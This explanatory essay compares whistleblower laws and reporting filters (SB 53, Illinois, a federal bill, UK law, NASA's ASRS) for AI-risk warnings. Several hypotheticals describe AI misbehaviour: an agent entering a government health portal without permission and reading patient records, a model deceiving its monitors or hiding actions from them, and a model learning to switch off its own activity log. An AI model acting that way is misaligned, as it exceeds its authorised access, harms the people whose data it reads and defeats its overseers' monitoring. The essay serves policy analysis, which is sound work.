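Stacey Platone, a labour relations manager at an airline, reported that an arrangement for paying pilots who did union work was costing the company money. The Administrative Review Board ruled against her in *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), holding that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the subjects listed in the statute, such as mail fraud or fraud against shareholders. An employee who noticed false accounts but did not connect them to shareholders could lose on this ground without any inquiry into why her employer had dismissed her.

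The board abandoned that test in *Sylvester*. Two employees of Parexel, a company that runs clinical trials, had reported that colleagues falsified trial data. The board held that they needed only to reasonably believe that the conduct was one of the listed kinds of violation. They did not have to establish every legal element of fraud, and a violation that was about to happen could count. Several federal appeals courts later adopted or deferred to this approach.

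The available totals show no large increase in claims afterwards. Gitau and colleagues cite about 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases by October 2010, or roughly 200 a year. OSHA averaged about 134 determinations a year from 2018 to 2023. The success rate also hardly changed, with employees winning 2.3% of the cases decided for either side up to June 2010 and 1.9% from 2018 to 2023.

These figures are too crude to isolate the effect of the wording. In 2010 Congress extended the law to subsidiaries and doubled the time for filing a complaint, both of which should have increased claims. It also created a separate right to sue and the SEC's reward programme, which may have drawn some employees away from OSHA. Some cases also did not depend on what the employee believed. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company,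 and a different belief standard would not have helped those employees.

### How Britain changed the role of good faith

British law used "good faith" to mean a proper motive rather than an honest belief. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 required both a reasonable belief and good faith for most reports. In *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a worker could fail the good faith requirement if her main motive was personal antagonism, even if she reasonably believed what she reported. Under that rule, an engineer who reported a real danger mainly to save his job might have had no protection.

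For disclosures made since 25 June 2013, a bad motive no longer defeats a claim, but a tribunal may cut the compensation by up to 25%. In exchange, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test mainly because workers had been using the law to complain about breaches of their own employment contracts.

The new public interest test is not very demanding. In *Chesterton v. Nurmohamed* (2017), a director at an estate agency had alleged that false accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including himself. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he reasonably believed his disclosure to be in the public interest, even though he was also concerned about his own pay. A warning about a catastrophe would easily pass the test, which screens out private grievances but does not require stronger evidence of danger.

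The reform's effect on the number of claims is hard to measure because about five weeks later, on 29 July 2013, the government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a whistleblowing case to an employment tribunal. The UK Supreme Court, which struck down the fees in 2017, found that they had reduced tribunal claims of all kinds by about two-thirds. The fees alone could therefore explain a fall in whistleblowing claims after the summer of 2013. The effect on success rates is also hard to measure, since the fees probably changed which workers thought a case was worth bringing.

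Comparing the years before June 2013 with those after July 2017 would avoid the effect of the fees, but other things had changed by then, including how courts read "public interest". Illinois may provide a better test. Its 2025 amendments replaced reasonable cause with good faith, but they also protected more kinds of internal report, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

### Three disclosures under the new AI laws

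Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows SB 53, with the same definitions of catastrophic risk and covered employee and the same requirement of reasonable cause. But the act leaves in place the state's general whistleblower law, which is looser in almost every respect.

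The table shows how these laws would apply to three hypothetical reports to a state attorney general, assuming that the employee works in the state concerned and that Congress has passed the federal bill in its current form.

| Disclosure | California | Illinois | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release show serious help with a biological weapon | Covered employees | Any employee who honestly believes in the danger | Employees and contractors, if they reasonably believe the company's response was inadequate |
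| An AI agent enters a government computer system without permission | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it involved a breach of law | Any employee who honestly believes it was illegal or dangerous | Employees and contractors who reasonably believe it involved a breach of federal law |
| Development is too fast | Probably nobody | Uncertain | Probably nobody |

#### Help with a weapon

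The first disclosure is Joan's letter, and SB 53 was written for people like her. If she worked in Chicago, she could choose between two Illinois laws, the new act and a general law, and would probably do better under the general one. The new act states that it creates no private right of action, so she might be unable to sue under it. It expressly preserves the general law, which lets employees sue.

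The federal bill has a timing problem. If Joan writes to the government the day after her test, before her managers have read the results, they have not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she told them first and waited to see whether they delayed the release, but an employee who fears that her managers will suppress the results has good reason not to wait.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would protect a contractor who ran the same test. It would probably not protect a researcher at an independent organisation that evaluates the model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues note that such a researcher is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, though she may know more about the model's dangers than most of the developer's employees and contractors do.

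#### An agent in a government system

For the second disclosure, suppose a developer is training an AI agent to do office work. The agent gets into a government health insurance portal without permission and reads patients' records. The developer stops the agent and tells nobody, and an engineer reports the intrusion.

SB 53's danger clause doesn't fit this case well. Its list of harmful conduct includes an unsupervised cyberattack, but reading records wouldn't cause 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. To rely on the clause, the engineer would have to be a covered employee and explain why this agent, or the next one, might do something much worse, such as shutting down hospital computers.

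She can qualify for protection more easily if she reports a suspected breach of the law, because section 1102.5 then protects her whatever her job is. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a government computer without authorization. It is uncertain whether a company commits that crime when nobody there intended the intrusion, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did.

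The intrusion might also be a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state. California's *Labor Code section 1107* includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the agent hid its actions from the company's monitors and the company missed the 15-day reporting deadline, the engineer could report that failure as a violation. Illinois gives developers only 72 hours, so an engineer there could do this sooner.

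The federal bill would protect an employee who reported a suspected federal computer crime. It would not protect a report that the company had only missed California's deadline, because the bill counts only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the bill to state laws on AI.

#### A warning about speed

In the third disclosure, a safety researcher writes that her company, like its rivals, is building powerful systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. She may be right, and many of her colleagues may agree. But she names no model, test or decision, so she would have trouble showing a "specific" danger under SB 53 or the federal bill. She also alleges no breach of law. *Chambers* would not help her either, because a police chief who said only that her force needed more money would have had a weaker case than one who named a road where accidents had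 increased.

Illinois' general law protects a good-faith belief that an employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger". The researcher might be protected if she only has to believe honestly that the danger is specific, but probably isn't if a court must first decide whether she described a specific danger. Illinois courts will have to choose between these readings. The second seems more likely, because the first would give the word "specific" almost no effect.

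She could turn her general complaint into a protected report if she has the facts. Suppose the company promised four weeks of testing for weapons risks in its published safety framework, and managers have cut this to five days to release a model in May. A large frontier developer that does not follow its framework violates SB 53, so any of its California employees may report the cut under section 1102.5. Broad-Cavanagh reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said at a 2024 Senate hearing that whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with other rules". Employees have to argue less often about whether a danger is specific when the law enforces more of a company's concrete promises.

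### What the 50-casualty line leaves out

According to LawAI, SB 53's threshold has no precedent in American whistleblower law. New York's general law, by contrast, can cover significant harm to a single person. A threshold usefully limits a new legal right to the dangers that worry legislators most, and it helps the Attorney General's office decide what kind of expertise to hire. But it produces odd results, because it depends more on the size of the worst plausible incident than on the expected harm.

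One hypothetical model has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, or 36 expected deaths. Another has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000, or 10 expected deaths. An employee could report the second as a catastrophic risk if a court accepted 1% as "material". She could not report the first, although it would probably kill more people.

Under the single-incident rule, 60 deaths from one poisoner's chemical weapon count together, but killings by 60 separate poisoners with one victim each are probably not covered. The list of harmful conduct also leaves out some large incidents. LawAI's guide, which discusses an early draft of SB 53, gives the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted list still omits conventional explosives.

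Even when a danger is on the list, an employee may have little idea how many people it threatens. Suppose Joan estimates that 1 to 100 people would try to use the model to make a pathogen, that each would have a 0.1% to 10% chance of success, and that each success would kill 10 to 1,000 people. Multiplying her low figures gives 0.01 expected deaths, and multiplying her high ones gives 10,000. She could defend either answer, though they differ by a factor of a million.

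Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of an incident above the threshold. She does not have to predict a single outcome, and a range that includes incidents with 1,000 deaths may be enough. But she has to decide whether to report before any court has said what "material" means, and a careful lawyer could not promise her that she would win. Because of this uncertainty, the threshold may deter more employees from reporting than it would disqualify from protection.

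### Whether higher stakes excuse weaker evidence

Supporters of looser standards argue that the law should accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. LawAI suggests protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also favours a good-faith standard because it would make protection simpler for employees (Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 quoted a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

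The break-even chance worked out earlier, 0.02% for a billion-dollar danger, partly supports them. Few employees with relevant knowledge would send a report that was less likely than that to be true.

But employees can easily claim high stakes. If the law required less evidence as the alleged harm grew, someone with only a hunch would do better to predict ten million deaths than sixty. Officials would then have to discount the largest predictions, including the sound ones. The break-even figure does not solve this problem, because an official can use it to decide when to investigate but not to judge how much a particular letter should change her mind. If she already thinks that one model in a thousand is dangerous, a letter that gives no grounds barely changes her estimate, and she has no more reason to investigate that model than any other.

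A hunch can be informative. A tester who has examined 50 models may sense that the next one is behaving strangely before she can explain why. A good-faith standard protects her if she reports her hunch then, while a reasonable-belief standard might require her to wait until she can explain it. In the meantime, the company may release the model.

A reasonable belief standard can also cover reports based on much weaker evidence than people on either side tend to assume, as long as the statute protects reports of a risk and not only of a harm. An engineer with sound reasons to think there is a 5% chance of disaster does not believe that a disaster will happen, but she does reasonably believe that there is a 5% risk of one and can say so without exaggerating. She needs a basis for the figure, such as a test result, a log or a comparison with earlier models.

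For employees like her, replacing reasonable cause with good faith would matter less than removing the 50-casualty threshold or covering more jobs. It would matter more to people who honestly fear a disaster but cannot explain why. Officials would also find those people's reports the hardest to check.

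## Screening, reporting channels and penalties for false reports

A state that fears unfounded reports can discourage them without changing the belief standard. It can limit who may report, direct reports to particular recipients, dismiss weak retaliation complaints early or punish people who lie. Each of these measures can also reduce the number of true reports.

### Limits on who may report

SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when they come from covered employees. One advantage, according to LawAI, is that the employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably also the best placed to assess a risk. A tester who probes models every day is less likely than a recruiter to mistake a routine result for a catastrophic risk.

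Nobody appears to have measured how much better informed these reports are. Many of the concerns in the NRC's record on materials licensees came from ordinary consumers. That record suggests that people with no technical role can send accurate reports when they describe something the regulator can look up.

The limit also excludes people who see dangers first-hand. AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses). SB 53 does not cover these contractors, although LawAI thinks that one who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. Outside organisations that evaluate models have no protection either, even when they help a government investigation. A developer can retaliate against them by ending their contract or refusing them access to its next model.

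If a law protects fewer people, the number of true reports lost depends on how many people know about each danger. As an illustration, suppose a tester, a contractor, a server engineer and a customer-support manager have all seen evidence of the same danger, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it if protected. If the law protects all four, the chance that at least one reports is 76%. If it protects only the tester and the others keep quiet, the chance is 30%. The gap would probably be smaller in practice because colleagues influence one another. But if only the tester were protected and never noticed the danger, nobody would report it.

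A contractor could tell a covered employee about a danger, and the employee could then report it. SB 53 requires the employee to have reasonable cause for her belief, but does not appear to require her to see the evidence before reporting. The contractor would still have no protection for telling her, and officials would find a second-hand account harder to check.

The limit does little to stop employees from using reports to avoid dismissal. Joan is a covered employee despite her poor review. A weak performer in sales can instead claim protection under section 1102.5 by alleging that the company broke SB 53's transparency rules.

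### Reports that stay inside the company

An internal report can clear up a misunderstanding before it reaches a regulator. For example, an engineer who finds logs of a model deceiving its monitors might learn from a colleague within an hour that the team had set up a test to provoke the deception. A regulator who received the same logs might need weeks to find that out.

SB 53's anonymous channel is meant to keep the company's attention on such reports. LawAI argues that the monthly updates reassure the employee and help her see when she needs to take her concern elsewhere, while the quarterly reports let directors oversee the channel itself. Neither is fast enough for an urgent danger. Joan's company planned to release the model in May. If she had used the channel on 2 April, the company would have had to send her a first update by about 2 May, and it could have waited until the end of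 June to tell its directors.

Her anonymity might not have lasted that long. If eight people had access to the model and only one had tested whether it would help with pathogens, her managers could guess who wrote the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying to identify her. The act requires a "reasonable" internal process without specifying who should run it. In-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, and an executive in charge of the channel might be the person an employee wants to report.

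Most research on reporting channels asks people what they would do, which may differ from what they do when their own jobs are at risk. In their review of this research, Bigus and Momsen find that employees generally prefer to report internally, but if nobody responds, they become less willing to report again or they report externally instead. Employees are also more willing to use a hotline run by an outside organisation, possibly because they expect more anonymity and less retaliation. A developer that hired an outside firm to run its hotline and answered reports promptly would therefore probably receive more reports and reduce the number that go to the regulator.

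A legislature could go further and protect only employees who report internally first. German labour courts long required this in most cases, with exceptions for serious crimes and for employers who had ignored an earlier report. Germany's whistleblower act of 2023, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and SB 53 all let employees choose whether to report internally first.

An internal-first rule would keep many honest mistakes from reaching regulators, but it might delay some of the best reports. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Dworkin and Baucus, who found that employees were more likely to go outside the company when they had more evidence and expected more retaliation. A regulator would most want to hear quickly from these employees.

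### A government office that can read the evidence

California now sends employees' warnings to the Attorney General and developers' reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not require either office to handle a whistleblower's report confidentially, although the Attorney General must protect employees' identities in his annual summary. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to compel a company to change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. An official who believes an employee's warning may therefore be unable to delay a model's release.

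In its guide for legislators, LawAI recommends a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated government office, preferably in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. At the time of writing, LawAI considered the natural choice to be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then collecting reports from AI developers.

To deal with Joan's letter, such an office would need a biologist, a machine learning engineer, and offline computers for reading her logs. It would also need the power to make the developer repeat her test while an official watched, and a quick way to reach someone who could delay the release. Because all the letters would arrive in one place, staff could group those about the same model. They could also restrict access to the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards.

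LawAI suggests that if developers worry about trade secrets, the law could protect only employees who report to this office. Developers could then accept a looser belief standard and wider coverage with less fear for their secrets, because every protected report would go to people trained to keep them. The downside depends on whether the rule also removes protection from internal reports.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the whistleblower protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, cover only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, so the Act did not protect him when the company dismissed him. Given this rule, a cautious lawyer would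 tell an employee to write to the SEC before speaking to her manager. An AI law with the same rule would encourage employees to send the government questions that a colleague could have answered, adding to the overload that the office receiving reports was supposed to manage.

A legislature can avoid this by continuing to protect internal reports but protecting outside reports only if they go to the office. True warnings would then be lost mainly when the office failed to act. The EU directive guards against that because, as Bigus and Momsen explain, it also protects people who go public if the authorities do nothing within a reasonable time or if the public interest is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no such exception, and adding one would bring back some of the risk to trade secrets.

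### How aviation handles smaller warnings

Some warnings are too minor or too uncertain to investigate individually but still worth collecting. American aviation has had a separate system for such warnings since 1976, when NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

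The FAA pays for ASRS but does not run it. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts, the FAA recognized that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else in aviation may send in a report, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to it:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they may send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
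2. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify the facts.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. It sends back the top strip of the form, which bears the person's name and the date, as proof of filing.
4. Analysts add the coded report to a public database and destroy the original.

The returned strip is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA can still find that he committed a violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

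- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that he lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

ASRS is designed to attract people who report to protect themselves, and critics fear that whistleblower laws will attract them too. This does less harm in aviation, because pilots who want immunity have to describe their own mistakes, and the exclusions deny immunity to those who broke a rule on purpose or cannot fly safely.

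The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. Volume has since grown, averaging about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025 (ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025). NASA's April 2026 newsletter gives a usual figure of more than 10,000 a month, though only 8,846 arrived in February 2026. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, gives an upper estimate of about 126,000 a year. Airlines forward roughly 85% of these electronically from their own reporting programmes.

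Processing the aviation safety reports that NASA receives costs about $3 million a year, or around $24 per report. The cost is low because NASA does not investigate whether each report is true. Since 1976 it has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or one for every 280. One recent alert prompted Los Angeles International Airport to promise a larger painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. Analysts can also search the other reports for patterns, a use that NASA would miss if it judged the system by the share of reports that led to action. NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented.

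### Whether AI near misses would fit

AI developers could face the same problem as the airlines in 1974. Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has learned to switch off its own activity log. Engineers fix the fault and nobody is hurt, but a rival training a similar model in a similar way does not know to look for it. SB 53 would not require the first developer to report this unless the model had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A confidential reporting system could collect such cases and warn other developers. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have developed their own reporting systems, but there appears to be no published trial of one across AI developers.

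AI reports would be much harder to make anonymous than aviation reports. A pilot's account of a confusing taxiway could come from any of thousands of crews. So few AI developers have publicly crossed SB 53's computing threshold that removing the company's name would hide very little, and a description of the training method might identify the team. Analysts could wait several months, publish cases in groups, and describe only the type of failure. They would probably have to keep the full reports out of any public database to protect trade secrets and avoid teaching criminals how to defeat safeguards.

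California also has less to offer people who report than the FAA, which can promise leniency because it issues pilots' licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employers. The state could promise not to fine a developer over a near miss that its staff report promptly. It would have to copy the FAA's exclusions and also exclude anything the developer is already required to report. Otherwise, companies could use the system to escape penalties for serious incidents.

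Joan's warning would not belong in a system like NASA's. After NASA's analysts process a report, they no longer know who wrote it, and an alert about an unnamed company's unnamed model would not stop a release. Such a system would need staff who recognized an urgent case on the first reading and, with the reporter's consent, passed it to an office that could investigate.

The cost per report would be higher than NASA's but still modest. If sorting a report takes four hours and each expert costs $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier, each report would cost about $750 and a thousand would cost $750,000. Moving vague but honest warnings out of the Attorney General's queue could be worth that much in a busy year, as long as employees knew which system to use.

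### Early dismissal of retaliation complaints

AIR21, the federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers, screens complaints about retaliation rather than reports of danger. Under U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 42121*, OSHA must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the employee makes an initial showing that a protected report contributed to the punishment. Even then, OSHA must not investigate if the employer proves it would have taken the same action without the report.

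The employee's part is easy if the punishment came soon after the report, because the Labor Department's AIR21 regulations normally treat close timing as sufficient. Joan, who was dismissed seven weeks after her letter, would pass. So would a colleague who reported an invented danger the day after a bad review and was dismissed soon afterward. An employee whose manager waited a year to demote her and left nothing in writing might fail, even though the retaliation was real.

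The employer's part of the screening is better suited to stopping weak claims. If Joan's company sent OSHA convincing records, the case would end within weeks. But the company would choose which records to send, and without an investigation nobody would look for the ones it left out. An employee with a good case could lose because the best evidence was on her employer's computers.

One AIR21 case closely resembles the misuse that critics describe. In *Occhione v. PSA Airlines* (2014), a first officer who had failed a check flight said he would go to the FAA. A judge found the statement too vague to be protected activity. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, the Administrative Review Board called this an error because AIR21 also protects employees who are "about to provide" information. He needed only a reasonable belief that he was about to report something the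 law covered, whether or not he had explained that to the airline. The board sent the case back without finding that the airline had retaliated. Under this reading, a pilot who fails a test can gain protection by threatening to report, provided he has a reasonable concern to report.

AIR21 also denies protection to an employee who deliberately causes a safety violation without being told to, and an AI law could usefully copy this clause. Such a rule would deny protection to an engineer who disabled a model's monitoring system and then reported that the model was unmonitored.

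If a complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, the Labor Department may make the employee pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. The department does not appear to publish how often it does this, and OSHA's outcome tables have no column for these awards. If it had imposed the maximum in all 330 aviation complaints that OSHA dismissed from 2018 to 2023, the total would have been $330,000. A $1,000 penalty is too small to deter an AI engineer with a large salary at stake, and it would cover only a small part of a developer's legal fees. An advantage of the low cap is that it does not scare off many honest employees.

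### Punishing people who lie

Article 23(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties" for people who knowingly report false information, and to provide compensation for the resulting damage. The article does not penalize honest mistakes. Germany's 2023 act goes further by also making whistleblowers liable for damage from grossly negligent false reports. If a careless warning delayed a major model by a month, the developer's losses could exceed the whistleblower's lifetime earnings.

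In the United States, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. That law would not normally apply to a lie in a letter to California's Attorney General, but California makes it a misdemeanour to report a crime to the Attorney General knowing that the report is false. An employee who invents a danger without alleging a crime may fall outside both laws, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter sets no penalty for false reports. Under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government, a whistleblower who brings a false claim in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's costs.

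There appear to be no published totals for how often European or American authorities use these penalties against whistleblowers. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin of 770 external reports about financial misconduct at US-listed companies between 2004 and 2014, of which 237, or 31%, were substantiated. They take this as evidence that whistleblowing can lead to unfounded or even frivolous claims. But the study does not show how many of the other 533 reports were lies, and so would have been subject to a penalty.

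Prosecutors would find it hard to punish lies about future dangers. To convict a whistleblower, they would have to show that she did not believe her own warning. They might be able to show this if she had edited the model's answers in her logs, but not if she had only made a pessimistic forecast.

Because lies are hard to prove, a fine has to be very large to deter them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a false report raises an employee's chance of keeping a $400,000 job for another year by 10 percentage points, which is worth $40,000 to him. If officials have a 5% chance of proving that he lied, the fine must exceed $800,000 to outweigh that gain. Suppose also that an honest colleague faces a 0.5% chance that officials wrongly decide she lied. An $800,000 fine gives her an expected cost of $4,000, and she could well be easier to deter than he is because she gains nothing personally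 by reporting.

No study appears to have tested whether penalties for false reports deter honest people from reporting. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Wainberg and Perreault, which Bigus and Momsen describe. Graduate students with auditing experience were less willing to report misconduct when a hotline's policy tried to reassure them by vividly describing possible retaliation and the protections against it. A prominent warning about prison might well have a stronger effect, so a state that adopts penalties should probably explain on the same page that honest mistakes are not crimes.

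### The filters side by side

Nobody has tested these filters against one another, so the table gives a judgement of how each would affect the three worries if a state added it to a law like SB 53.

| Filter | Reports made to avoid dismissal | Loss of trade secrets | Too many reports | True reports most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect only covered employees | Little effect | Some reduction | Large reduction | Those from contractors and staff in other jobs |
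| Require an internal report first | Little effect | Some reduction | Fewer honest mistakes | Urgent ones, and those about managers |
| Protect outside reports only to a secure office | None | Large reduction | Faster sorting, but no fewer reports | Those the office ignores |
| Collect near misses separately | None | Depends on removing details | Large reduction in minor reports | Urgent ones that staff fail to pass on |
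| Require an initial showing of retaliation | Some reduction | None | None | Those from employees who doubt they could prove retaliation |
| Punish knowing lies | Deters only provable lies | None | Little effect | Those from honest people who fear a mistake |

A legislature that adopts several filters loses more true reports than any single row shows. If three filters each stop 20% of the true reports that reach them, only about half get through. The loss would be smaller if the filters stopped the same reports, but they will usually stop different ones, such as a contractor's warning, an urgent complaint about a manager and a nervous engineer's honest guess.
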